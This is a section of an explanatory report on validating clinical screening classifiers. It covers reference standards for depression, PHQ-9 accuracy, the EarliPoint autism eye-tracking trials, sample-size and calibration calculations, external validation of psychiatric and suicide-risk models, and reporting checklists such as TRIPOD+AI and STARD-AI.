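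For depression, the usual compromise is a diagnostic interview with one trained interviewer. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool*, describe two kinds. In a semistructured interview, the interviewer asks standard questions, adds others and uses clinical judgement to decide whether a symptom is present. In a fully structured interview, the interviewer reads a script and adds nothing, which may make the results more consistent but less accurate.

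The clinician version of the SCID-5, a semistructured interview, takes 45 to 90 minutes, according to *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders‐Clinician Version (SCID‐5‐CV)*. A study with 1,000 participants would therefore need 750 to 1,500 hours of interviewing. Interviewers also disagree with each other, but a team can check how well its own interviewers agree with fairly little extra work. In *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, a second rater, blind to the first rating, watched recordings of 10% of the interviews, and the kappa for major depression was 0.84.

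Diagnosis codes, which health services keep for administration and billing, cost little to use once a team has access to the records. *Validation of a case definition for depression in administrative data* explains that researchers turned to them because interviews are slow and expensive. But codes miss most cases. *Assessing the accuracy of using diagnostic codes from administrative data* tested whether codes show why a doctor prescribed an antidepressant. When the reason was depression, 30% of patients under 65 and 16% of older patients had a matching code, although about 80% of the depression codes were correct. *Validation of key behaviourally based mental health diagnoses in administrative data* found that, among US veterans with depression, codes captured at most 17% of the suicide attempts described in the patients' notes.

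A classifier trained on diagnostic codes learns which patients have a diagnosis on file. If it correctly flags a depressed patient who has no code, the study counts this as a false positive. The accuracy of a particular set of codes is also hard to establish. *Systematic review and assessment of validated case definitions for depression* found three usable studies among 2,014 abstracts, and their reference standards ranged from medical charts to a postal questionnaire. Checking a code against a chart shows only whether the code matches what the doctor wrote, which may be wrong.

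A self-report questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 takes a few minutes and almost no staff time. It records symptoms but not their causes, so physical illness or bereavement can raise the score. Some people also hide their symptoms, fail to notice them or fill in the form carelessly.

Research on text often uses an even weaker reference standard. A team collects posts by people who have written that they were diagnosed with depression, or by members of a depression forum, and treats everyone else as healthy. This is nearly free and can supply very many examples. But someone who mentions a diagnosis may have recovered, and some of the supposedly healthy users are depressed and have not said so. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DepressLLM*, warn that both problems can add substantial noise. The errors are probably not random. Forum members write about the forum's subject, so a classifier can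 score well by recognising the topic, which does not help it identify a patient who has never thought of their trouble as depression.

### How accurate the PHQ-9 is

Many classifiers use the PHQ-9 as their reference standard, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly than most questionnaires. For *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (2021), Negeri, Levis and colleagues obtained individual records from 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and analysed the studies separately by type of interview. The MINI, which has its own row below, is a short, fully structured interview designed to err on the side of including too many people.

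| Reference interview | Studies | Participants | Sensitivity at 10 or more | Specificity at 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semistructured | 47 | 11,234 | 85% | 85% |
| Fully structured, except the MINI | 20 | 17,167 | 64% | 88% |
| MINI | 33 | 16,102 | 74% | 89% |

The widely quoted 85% for both figures therefore applies only when the questionnaire is compared with semistructured interviews. The questionnaire and its threshold are the same in every row, but sensitivity is 21 percentage points lower against fully structured interviews.

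Negeri and colleagues attribute the gap to false diagnoses by the scripted interviews. Suppose clinicians would diagnose depression in 100 people in a sample, and the PHQ-9 flags 85 of them. A scripted interview diagnoses the same 100 and another 50 who are not depressed. If the PHQ-9 flags 15% of those 50, as it does other people without depression, it flags about 93 of the 150 people diagnosed, and its sensitivity appears to be 62%. That is close to the 64% in the table, although the PHQ-9 still flags 85 of the 100 people who are depressed.

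Two classifiers tested against different interviews are therefore hard to compare, and a company could improve its figures by changing the interview. The PHQ-9 threshold matters as well. Against semistructured interviews, a threshold of 5 gives 98% sensitivity and 53% specificity, while a threshold of 15 gives 52% sensitivity and 96% specificity. The claim that a model "detects depression as defined by the PHQ-9" means little without the threshold.

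### What a classifier inherits from PHQ-9 labels

Among 1,000 clinic patients with a 10% prevalence of depression, the PHQ-9 flags 85 of the 100 who have it and 135 of the 900 who don't. A classifier that reproduced these 220 positive and 780 negative labels perfectly would have 100% sensitivity and specificity against the PHQ-9, but only 85% of each against a diagnostic interview.

Now suppose that the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity against the PHQ-9 labels. It flags 198 of the 220 people labelled as depressed and 78 of the 780 labelled as healthy, 276 in all. If its errors have nothing to do with who is really depressed, it flags 90% of the 85 cases that the questionnaire caught and 10% of the 15 that it missed:

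0.90 × 85 + 0.10 × 15 = 78 of the 100 real cases.

The same reasoning gives 0.90 × 135 + 0.10 × 765 = 198 false alarms among the 900 people without depression.

| | Against PHQ-9 labels | Against an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 78% |
| Specificity | 90% | 78% |
| Positive predictive value | 72% | 28% |

A study that stopped at the PHQ-9 would report the left-hand column, and a clinic that bought the tool would get the right-hand one.

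A model trained on questionnaire scores might be right where the questionnaire was wrong, because what people write or say could reveal depression that they did not report on the form. Moon and colleagues trained a language model on transcripts in which 3,699 people in South Korea described a happy memory and a painful one, using each person's PHQ-9 score as the label. Two psychiatrists then reviewed 16 people about whom the model had been very confident but had disagreed with the questionnaire. Both psychiatrists agreed with the model in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other in the other four.

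This support is weaker than it sounds. The psychiatrists do not seem to have been blinded to the model's reasoning or the questionnaire scores, since their comments discuss both. They reviewed only the cases where the model and the questionnaire disagreed, and might have overruled the model just as often where the two agreed. In most of the 12 cases, they judged that someone who had scored below 5 was depressed. Pooled figures from semistructured interviews suggest that only about 2% of people with major depression score that low. The psychiatrists often rated the depression as mild, so their judgment and the score could both be right, but they had only the person's account of two memories to judge from. One participant had talked about a son who had died, and a reviewer commented that the model had given too much weight to distress that anyone would expect.

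Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) also suspected that some of their labels were wrong in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*. Their model estimates a user's PHQ-9 score from the first week of conversation with Ash, a chatbot made by their employer, Slingshot AI. They had another language model compare transcripts with scores, and it flagged a direct contradiction in 10.1% of all cases and 33.3% of those with scores in the lowest band. Another 7.1% of users had given the same answer to all nine questions. Some of this is probably careless form-filling, but nobody interviewed the users, so they cannot separate errors in the questionnaire from errors by the model that audited it.

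### Recruitment, blinding and timing

In a prospective study, the team fixes the classifier, threshold and analysis, then recruits people and follows a set protocol. A retrospective study uses existing data, which is faster and cheaper but limits the study to people who have both the text and the label. Tieleman and colleagues could use only Ash users who had completed the PHQ-9, and they acknowledge that these were neither a majority nor a random subset. Of those users, 81.8% scored 10 or more, so a program that flagged everyone would have been correct for about four in five of them.

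Recruitment can distort estimates of accuracy even in a prospective study. The safest method is to invite every eligible patient consecutively. In *The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for detection of major depressive disorder*, Zuithoff, Vergouwe and colleagues (2010) recruited 1,338 people in the waiting rooms of Dutch general practices, regardless of why they had come. The researchers then used a fully structured interview, so even with good recruitment they may have had to settle for a less thorough reference standard.

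The cheaper method is to recruit known patients and healthy volunteers separately. This leaves out the people who are hardest to classify, such as those with mild depression, or with grief or anxiety that resembles it. The tool then looks more accurate than it will be in a clinic, an error known as spectrum bias. The mix of people can also make a tool look worse. When Negeri and colleagues analysed only people with no existing diagnosis or treatment, the people a service would screen, the specificity of the PHQ-9 rose from 85% to 89%.

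Clinicians making the diagnosis must not see the classifier's output, which may influence their judgement, and staff running the test must not know the diagnosis, which may affect how they run it. Text input may also contain the answer, which is why Karlin and colleagues masked the questionnaire in their phone calls. When Moon and colleagues tested their model on a public set of clinical interviews, the phrases behind its predictions included "no diagnosis of depression". A model that relies on such phrases may do well in the test but be of little use for people who have not yet been assessed.

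The text and the reference standard should also describe the same period. The PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, and Negeri and colleagues excluded studies that left more than two weeks between the questionnaire and the interview. Ash users filled in the form before their first conversation, and the model analyzed what they wrote over the following week, so some apparent contradictions could be real changes in mood. The gap can be years when the text comes from social-media posts.

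Finally, researchers have to decide how to handle indeterminate results, in which the tool does not classify someone. Leaving them out nearly always improves the figures. The model built by Moon and colleagues classified 72.8% of people correctly when it classified everyone. When it was limited to classifications with a confidence of at least 0.95, it was right 92.9% of the time but classified only 11.5% of people. A fair report gives the number of people left out and recalculates the accuracy twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative.

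### Matching the study to the intended purpose

*FDA Perspective* (Gupta, 2025), a set of slides for the agency's November 2025 advisory meeting, advises companies on validating mental-health diagnostics. Gupta helps run the FDA team that reviews autism aids. The study design should match the proposed intended use, including how far a clinician is involved and whether the product needs a prescription. The company should define an appropriate way to determine "clinical truth", the FDA's term for what the reference standard establishes. It should also know how clinicians make the same assessment now, because a new measurement is worth little if it adds nothing to theirs.

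The evidence needed depends on what the tool does. A tool that measures severity should be accurate and precise, and give stable results when someone repeats the test. The maker of a diagnostic aid needs to understand how clinicians will combine its result with the other information they have. For a monitoring tool, the company may need to follow people over time and show that the tool detects clinically important changes. Gupta also mentioned tools that predict an event, such as self-harm within a certain period. Validating those means waiting to see whether the event happens, which is the natural reference standard.

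By this test, the Ash study does not yet support its conclusion. Tieleman and colleagues present their results as support for passive monitoring of depression, but they had only one questionnaire score per user. Their model ranks users by severity fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.88 at the threshold of 10. Testing whether it can detect that a particular user is getting worse would require repeated scores from the same people.

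Gupta did not name an acceptable reference standard for any condition. In its briefing for the same meeting, the FDA asks for well-controlled prospective trials with endpoints chosen in advance, but the briefing is a discussion document, not formal guidance. A company therefore has to propose its own standard and persuade the reviewers to accept it.

### EarliPoint, an eye-tracking test for autism

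EarliPoint, made by the American company EarliTec, shows how much these choices can affect the results. A device tracks where a young child looks while watching short videos of other children playing, and software turns the recording into a result for a clinician. The main trial ran at six US specialist centres in 2018 and 2019, with children aged 16 to 30 months whom clinicians had referred for possible autism.

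*Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis* (2023) describes a study with a strong design. Specialists diagnosed each child using standardised protocols and without seeing the eye-tracking result, and the staff who ran the device did not know the diagnosis. Each child completed everything in one day. The specialists also recorded whether they were certain of each diagnosis. The FDA's clearance summary (2025) gives results for the 475 children with complete data and for those with a certain diagnosis. Subtracting the second group from the first gives the results for the children whose diagnosis was uncertain.

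| Children | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 475 | 71.0% (157 of 221) | 80.7% (205 of 254) |
| Experts certain | 335 | 78.0% (117 of 150) | 85.4% (158 of 185) |
| Experts uncertain | 140 | 56% (40 of 71) | 68% (47 of 69) |

The figures in the last row are imprecise because the groups are small, but the drop is large and illustrates spectrum bias. A trial that recruited only clear cases would have produced figures close to those in the middle row, which are the ones the company advertises. A brochure from EarliTec (2024) gives 78.0% and 85.4% as the "diagnostic accuracy" of a study of 505 children.

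A buyer should start from the 71.0% and 80.7%, because they cover all the children the centres assessed. It is reasonable to set aside the children the experts were unsure about, since if the experts were close to guessing, a disagreement with them is weak evidence about the device. But those children made up 29% of the sample, and they are the ones for whom a clinician would most like a second opinion.

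The experts may also have erred in less visible ways. The Transmitter's *Tablet-based tool to spot autism validated in two studies* (2023) reports that they diagnosed autism more often in Black children than in white children, and more often in Hispanic children than in others, while the device showed no such pattern. Its developers regard this as an advantage, which it could be if the experts were biased. But the device could also have missed a real difference between the groups of children who reached these centres. Comparing the device with the same experts cannot settle which is true, because every disagreement is counted as the device's mistake.

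EarliPoint's trial now matches its intended use less closely than it once did. The earlier clearance limited the tool to specialised developmental-disability centres. In March 2025, the FDA cleared new wording that lets any qualified clinician use it for a child about whom a parent, caregiver or health professional has concerns. EarliTec described the change as a clarification and relied on the same trial, in which 46.5% of the children had autism. A smaller share of the children seen by an ordinary paediatrician will have autism, so a larger share of positive results will be wrong.

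The autism researcher Lonnie Zwaigenbaum told The Transmitter in 2023 that nobody had evaluated the device for population screening. If 1 in 36 children has autism, as US health officials then estimated, and the device were as accurate in screening as in the trial, fewer than one in ten positive results would be correct.

In March 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a version for children up to age seven that can also return a "borderline" result, which advises further assessment. When the company reanalysed the first trial with this category, sensitivity among children whose diagnosis was certain rose from 78.0% to 84.8%, according to the clearance summary reproduced in Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026). The device identified the same 117 autistic children in both analyses, but 12 whom it had previously missed now counted as borderline and were excluded from the calculation.

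The second trial covered older children, from 31 months, and 477 of them had a diagnosis made with certainty. The device classified 108 of these (23%) as borderline. Its reported sensitivity of 77.1% and specificity of 78.6% exclude these borderline results. If borderline counts as negative, sensitivity falls to 63.5% and specificity rises to 84.5%. If it counts as positive, sensitivity is 81% and specificity is 57%. The last pair is probably closest to what a clinic would experience, since it has to assess the borderline children further as well as the positive ones.

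According to the summary, sensitivity was 80.2% and specificity was 81.3% for both trials together. Those figures come from 676 of the 1,064 children, because the company left out 252 whose diagnosis was uncertain and 136 whose result was borderline.

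## Testing on large and varied data from outside

A study with a sound reference standard still describes only the people who took part in it. Developers need an external validation to find out how a finished classifier performs elsewhere, and they have to decide how many people to test and how varied those people should be.

### How many people to test

Sensitivity is a share of the true cases, so its precision depends on how many true cases a study contains, whatever the total number of participants. For a 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that 95 in 100 such studies would capture the true value), the number needed is approximately:

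cases = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) × (1.96 ÷ margin of error)²

Suppose a team expects a sensitivity of 85% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points. It needs 0.85 × 0.15 × (1.96 ÷ 0.05)², or about 196 people who have the condition. In a clinic where 10% of patients have it, the team must test about 1,960 people to find them.

| Margin of error | Cases needed | People to test at 10% prevalence | People to test at 2% prevalence |
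|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 49 | 490 | 2,450 |
| 5 points | 196 | 1,960 | 9,800 |
| 2.5 points | 784 | 7,840 | 39,200 |

*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula with prevalence built in, and similar formulas for specificity and the predictive values. The clinic study of 1,960 people needs no extra recruitment to estimate these other measures. With 1,764 non-cases, a specificity of 85% has a margin of error of less than 2 percentage points, and with about 431 flagged people, a positive predictive value of 39% has a margin of about 5 points.

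The calculation starts from a guess at the tool's sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 75%, the same precision requires 288 cases, so the result will be less certain if the tool does worse than its makers hoped. Some participants will also drop out or leave questions blank, so the team has to recruit extra people.

Interviewing 1,960 people with the SCID-5 would take 1,470 to 2,940 hours. Researchers can reduce this time by interviewing everyone the tool flags and a random sample of the people it does not flag, then weighting the sample to represent everyone who was not flagged. The resulting estimates are somewhat less precise, because each missed case in the sample represents several in the clinic.

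A model's complexity does not affect how many cases are needed to validate it. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* explains that a validation study does not involve learning how the inputs relate to the condition. A large neural network therefore needs no more test cases than a simple points score.

Small test sets are common in depression research. One widely used collection of recorded interviews reserves only 56 people for its official test. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) ran 96 versions of a model on that test. The version with the best score came first in only 32.3% of repeated resamples of the 56 people, and it ranked 41st in cross-validation on the other participants. If a company advertises the best score on such a test, that score may be due to luck.

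### Models that report a risk

If a tool reports a risk as well as a flag, the study also has to measure calibration. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, set out separate sample-size calculations for four measures and advise using the largest answer:

- The observed/expected ratio is the number of cases found divided by the number the model predicted. It should be 1.
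- The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are spread out correctly. It should also be 1, and a lower value means that high risks are too high and low risks too low.
- The AUROC measures ranking.
- Net benefit weighs the cases found against the false alarms at a chosen threshold.

One example is a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, an outcome that occurs in 43% of them. Measuring the model's AUROC precisely required 347 patients, its observed/expected ratio 423, and its calibration slope 949. Net benefit required fewer than half as many patients as the calibration slope.

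Researchers used to rely on a rule of thumb of at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve, which plots observed against predicted risk. Riley and colleagues tested the rule by simulating many studies of a perfectly calibrated model. With 233 patients, 100 of whom had the outcome, the observed risk along most of the curve varied by 20 to 25 percentage points from study to study. With 949 patients, it varied by 5 to 15 points. With 2,137, it still varied by 5 to 10 points, and Riley and colleagues thought so small an improvement would be hard to justify given the cost.

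The number of patients a study needs also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread, which developers often do not publish. If the new patients are more alike than those in the development data, the study needs more of them. A pilot study can help estimate the spread, and its participants can count towards the final total.

Whittle and colleagues recommend adding their threshold formulas to these calculations only where there is a clinical reason to use a threshold. In screening there usually is, because a service has to decide whom to assess. If a tool reports only a flag and not the estimated risk, a team cannot check the tool's calibration and can use only the threshold formulas.

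### What has to vary

Testing a model on a million records from one hospital can still give misleading results, because all the patients share that hospital's referral habits, staff and computer system. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.78 on images held back from training. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, build and pain, the AUROC fell to 0.67. It fell to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, because much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from how the hospital handled its patients.

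A model that reads mental-health records could use clues such as which clinic a GP chose for the referral. Testing at several sites can expose this if the sites differ in staff and record-keeping. The sites' measurement methods also matter. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model trained on cruder measurements can become less accurate when given better ones.

Models have more difficulty ranking patients whose conditions are similar in severity. In one study of 104 models for heart disease, the median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in external data. It rose to 0.68 after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, so about a third of the drop came from testing on a more uniform group. The same model can therefore score higher in a mixed population than in a specialist clinic.

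**Age, sex, ethnicity and language** matter because the same input can indicate a different risk in different groups. For example, suicide among American Indians and Alaska Natives is more concentrated in young people than it is in the US population generally (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024, *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*). A model trained on other Americans could therefore misjudge how risk changes with age in this group. When a questionnaire or transcript is in another language, a translated phrase may not have the same clinical meaning.

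Other illnesses, such as anxiety and physical disease, can resemble depression, so a study that excludes people who have them leaves out many of those the tool is most likely to wrongly flag as depressed.

A tool's risk estimates can become less accurate over time, even in the hospital that built it. Van Calster and colleagues cite several models for predicting kidney injury, built from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals. The models kept an AUROC of around 0.75 until 2012, but they increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury became less common.

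### Measuring the spread between sites

A developer with data from only a few sites can build the model on all the sites but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this until each site has been left out once. *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model for adults hospitalised* describes using this method with eight NHS regions for a covid-19 model. Splitting patients at random would be a weaker test, because each region's peculiarities would then appear in both the training and the test data.

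Internal-external cross-validation tests the method of building a model, because the developer rebuilds the model in each round. The finished model still needs to be tested on data from elsewhere. When there are hundreds of sites, Riley, Ensor and colleagues suggest setting aside 20 or more from the start, chosen to cover a wide range of settings (*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, 2016).

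The study should then report the result for each site and the spread between them, as well as the average. A confidence interval shows how precisely the study has measured the average. A service that was not in the study needs a prediction interval, which shows where the result for a new site will probably fall. A common formula is:

average ± t × √(variance between sites + squared standard error of the average)

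The multiplier t depends on the number of sites. Suppose ten clinics test a classifier and its average sensitivity is 85%, with a standard error of 2 points. The true sensitivity varies between clinics with a standard deviation of 5 points. The confidence interval runs from about 81% to 89%. For ten sites, t is 2.31, so the prediction interval is 85 ± 2.31 × √(25 + 4), or about 73% to 97%. A clinic that looked only at the confidence interval would be unprepared for a sensitivity of 75%, which is quite possible. (Analysts usually do this calculation on a log-odds scale, which keeps the upper limit below 100%.)

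With three sites, t is 12.7 and the interval is too wide to be useful, even if each site recruits thousands of people. A study therefore needs enough sites as well as enough cases.

The difference between the two intervals can be large. The 2016 paper by Riley and colleagues describes 12 studies, with 10,014 patients in total, of a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. On average, the model predicted 1.02 times as many cases as there were, but the prediction interval ran from 0.38 to 2.72. In a new place, the model might predict well under half the true number of cases or nearly three times as many.

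### Subgroups

An average can also hide differences between groups of people. Riley and colleagues compared two calculators of heart-disease risk, QRISK2 and the Framingham score, in 1.1 million British women. Both predicted almost the right number of cases overall, with expected/observed ratios of 1.01 and 1.03. QRISK2 remained accurate when the researchers split the women by age. The Framingham score overestimated the risk at ages 40 to 64 and underestimated it at 70 to 74, and these errors largely cancelled out in the overall ratio.

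To measure a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 percentage points, a study needs about 196 people with the condition in every subgroup it reports on. If an ethnic group makes up 5% of a clinic's patients and 10% of that group has the condition, the team would have to test 39,200 patients to find 196 cases in the group. Recruiting directly from the group would reduce this to 1,960. Comparing two groups with the same precision takes even more cases, because a margin of 5 points in each group gives a margin of about 7 points on the difference.

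Even a very large dataset can contain too few cases to test a tool on some groups of patients. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) used records of 755,322 outpatient visits at UMass Memorial Health, a health system in Massachusetts. Only 1,141 of those visits were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. Among Black patients in the test data, one person seen in primary care and 12 seen in specialist mental-health care made an attempt. With one case, measured sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%, and with 12, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

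The models did worse for Black patients, and in some tests they detected none of the attempts. Most also failed the four-fifths rule, which says one group's rate should be at least 80% of another's. The models may well be unfair, but with so few cases, the results could also be due to chance.

A slightly lower AUROC within a subgroup is expected. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, another study of suicide prediction, explains that characteristics such as sex help a model rank the whole population, but not a group whose members all share them. Larger drops are more worrying. In *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, the AUROC for people with a history of psychiatric hospital treatment was between 0.51 and 0.74, depending on the comparison group, and significantly lower than for the full sample. Mental-health services would particularly want an accurate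 ranking of these patients.

### Calibration, recalibration and net benefit

Suppose a model assigns each of 1,000 clinic patients one of four levels of depression risk, and interviews then show that 100 of them have depression.

| Predicted risk | People | Cases predicted | Cases found | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 70 | 25 | 3.6% |
| 25% | 150 | 37.5 | 15 | 10% |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 15 | 25% |
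| 75% | 90 | 67.5 | 45 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 205 | 100 | 10% |

The AUROC is about 0.8, as good as that of many published models. However, the model predicted more than twice as many cases as there were. In every row, the predicted odds are three times the real odds, so the clinic can recalibrate the model by dividing its predicted odds by three. A prediction of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) becomes 50% (1 to 1). This doesn't change the order in which the model ranks people, so the AUROC stays the same.

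To see whether recalibration matters, suppose the clinic wants to assess anyone with a risk of at least 20%. By choosing that threshold, it accepts up to four unnecessary assessments for each case found. Net benefit uses the same exchange rate:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ number of people

Here p is the threshold risk. At 20%, each false alarm cancels a quarter of a true case.

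| Policy | People assessed | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 300 | 75 | 225 | 18.75 |
| Recalibrated model | 150 | 60 | 90 | 37.5 |
| Assess everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | −125 |
| Assess nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recalibration doubles the net benefit. The recalibrated model misses 15 more cases than the original but raises 135 fewer false alarms, which is worthwhile if one missed case counts as much as four false alarms. A clinic more worried about missed cases should choose a lower threshold. At 10%, the original model would flag all 1,000 patients, so the clinic might as well not use it, whereas the recalibrated model would flag 300.

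EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, came to overestimate risk. According to Van Calster and colleagues, by 2011 it was predicting an average risk of 7.6% in Great Britain and Ireland, when only 2.8% of patients died. Its AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, had stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 for a decade, so monitoring AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem.

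One measure of calibration is not enough. Riley and colleagues tested a heart-attack model that had an observed/expected ratio of 1.01 but a calibration slope of only 0.72, because it overestimated high risks. They still thought it could be useful, since it was accurate for predicted risks between 5% and 10%, where doctors would be making decisions and errors matter most.

Recalibration can correct the risk estimates of a model that already ranks patients well by risk. When researchers tested a breast-cancer model in eight countries, the prediction interval for its calibration slope was 0.41 to 1.58. It narrowed to 0.93 to 1.08 after they re-estimated the underlying death rate in each country. But a service needs local patients with known outcomes to recalibrate a model this way, and this kind of recalibration cannot improve how well the model ranks patients.

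A threshold carried over from another setting can fail even when the model still ranks patients well. Josselyn and colleagues trained a suicide-risk model on specialist mental-health visits and applied it to primary care in the same health system. It ranked patients almost as well as a model trained on primary-care visits, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.80. But at the default threshold of 50%, it detected none of the suicide attempts, while the primary-care model detected 22%.

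### How psychiatric models perform outside their source

Developers of psychiatric models have seldom tested them on outside data. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, a review of 308 models in studies up to September 2020, found that only about a fifth had been externally validated. It judged 94.5% of the models to be at high risk of bias, largely because of poor analysis.

The best-known failure involved models that predicted how patients would respond to schizophrenia drugs. *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018) described an experiment with data from five antipsychotic trials, which had 1,511 participants and recorded the same 125 facts about each at the start. The models used these facts to predict whether a patient's symptom score would fall by at least 25% in four weeks. Chekroud and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that such models were accurate within the trial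 that supplied their data but no better than chance in the others. Training a model on several trials together did not help it predict outcomes in the one left out.

These were well-run trials of similar drugs for the same illness, so the result is a serious warning to anyone who relies on internal validation. It may apply less strongly to screening. Predicting how someone will respond to a drug is harder than detecting a condition they already have, because the response depends heavily on events that have yet to happen.

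Some later models have performed better on new groups of patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models of antipsychotic response built from 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Each group's model predicted remission in the other group with 63.5% to 65.7% accuracy, on a measure where guessing gives 50%, so the models still misclassified many patients.

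*Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* (Richter, Emden and colleagues, 2025) reports more success in predicting the severity of depression. The team trained a model on 366 inpatients in Germany, using only five measures for each: general functioning, two personality traits, physical complaints and emotional abuse in childhood. In nine outside samples, the correlation between predicted and actual severity ranged from 0.48 to 0.73. It was lowest in a general-population sample that lacked three of the five measures, for which the team had filled in typical values.

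The study suggests that simple models with widely available inputs can work in new settings. But all the participants had a diagnosis of depression or said they had once received one, so the study does not show whether the model could tell people with depression from people without it. General functioning also partly measures how ill someone is, which makes severity easier to predict.

External tests of suicide-risk models have given mixed results, even for what appears to be a single model. The Mental Health Research Network, a group of US health systems, published models that predict suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit from diagnoses, prescriptions and PHQ-9 scores. Josselyn and colleagues applied them unchanged in Massachusetts, where the AUROC was 0.67 in primary care and 0.65 in specialist care. Models they retrained on local data did much better, but the gap is probably overstated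 because the team split the data by visit, so the same patient could appear in both training and test data.

The network's primary-care model had an AUROC of 0.81 at an Indian Health Service site in the south-western United States, where 94% of the patients tested were American Indian or Alaska Native. Haroz and colleagues had expected it to fail there. A model from Vanderbilt University had an AUROC of 0.68 on the same patients, about the same as the site's existing screening (0.66).

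The mix of patients may explain part of the difference between the two places. The Massachusetts study included only people with a mental-health diagnosis, while the other covered most kinds of visit, and a broader mix is easier to rank. Even where the model performed better, finding about 35% of the attempts would have required staff to follow up 50 flagged visits for each attempt found, compared with 39 using existing screening, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's main advantage is that staff can lower its threshold to find more attempts, though finding 70% would take 123 follow-ups for each one.

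Classifiers that analyze text or speech can fail for reasons specific to those kinds of data. Ishikawa and Duke tested two public depression models that had nearly perfect scores on their own datasets, and both did substantially worse on recordings from other sources.

### One large study or many local tests

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. A single external study tests a model in one setting at one time, and even dozens of good results do not guarantee that the next will be good. They therefore recommend validating a model locally before a service adopts it, then monitoring and updating it. They also object to journals requiring an external validation for every new model, because this encourages researchers to publish whichever external result looks best.

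Using a model can also make its predictions wrong. If a suicide-risk model leads staff to help high-risk patients and that help prevents some attempts, the model will seem to have overestimated the risk. A service that recalibrated it to the new, lower rate might then withdraw help from people who still need it.

There are good reasons to test locally, but a single service rarely has enough patients to do it alone. A clinic that assesses 500 new patients a year, 10% of whom have depression, will see 50 cases. With that many cases, a sensitivity estimate of 85% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The clinic would need nearly four years to collect the 196 cases required to reduce the margin to 5 points, and the manufacturer might have replaced the model by then.

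A large study across many sites and a small local test work best together. The large study gives a prediction interval for the tool's performance at a new site, and the local test shows whether performance at the service falls within that interval or whether there is an obvious problem, such as twice as many flags as expected. A modest local check may be enough if the interval is narrow, but if it runs from 60% to 95%, a service would be unwise to adopt the tool without substantial testing of its own.

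### Reporting and appraisal checklists

Buyers can judge a validation study only if the paper describes it fully. Researchers have developed three checklists for AI studies, each with a different use.

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for authors reporting on building or testing a prediction model. It covers topics including where the data came from, how the authors handled missing values, how well the model performed and what they did about fairness. According to *powerROC (2025)*, which describes a sample-size calculator, the checklist also requires authors to justify the size of a validation study. An older extension, TRIPOD-Cluster, deals with data from several sites.

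PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge whether a study's participants, inputs, outcome or analysis could have biased the result, and whether the study applies to their own patients. The original PROBAST, which it updates, includes checks on whether the researchers determined the outcome without knowing the model's inputs, and whether they kept those inputs out of the outcome's definition. A depression model that used PHQ-9 answers to predict the PHQ-9 total would fail the second check.

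STARD-AI (2025) applies to studies that compare an AI test with a reference standard, as the EarliPoint trials did. It requires study reports to account for every participant, including those with indeterminate results, and to describe the data and the version of the software tested. It suits tools that flag a possible condition, while TRIPOD+AI suits tools that estimate a risk. A study of a tool that does both may need to follow both guidelines.

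Medical-device law in the United States, Great Britain and the EU does not require TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI or PROBAST+AI for approval. Journals are more likely to require them, but many companies never publish their validation studies there. A service considering a tool can ask the company for a completed TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI checklist and then use PROBAST+AI to appraise the study. It needs to do both, because a company can report a badly designed study in full.

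## Why text classifiers fail on new data and how to test for it

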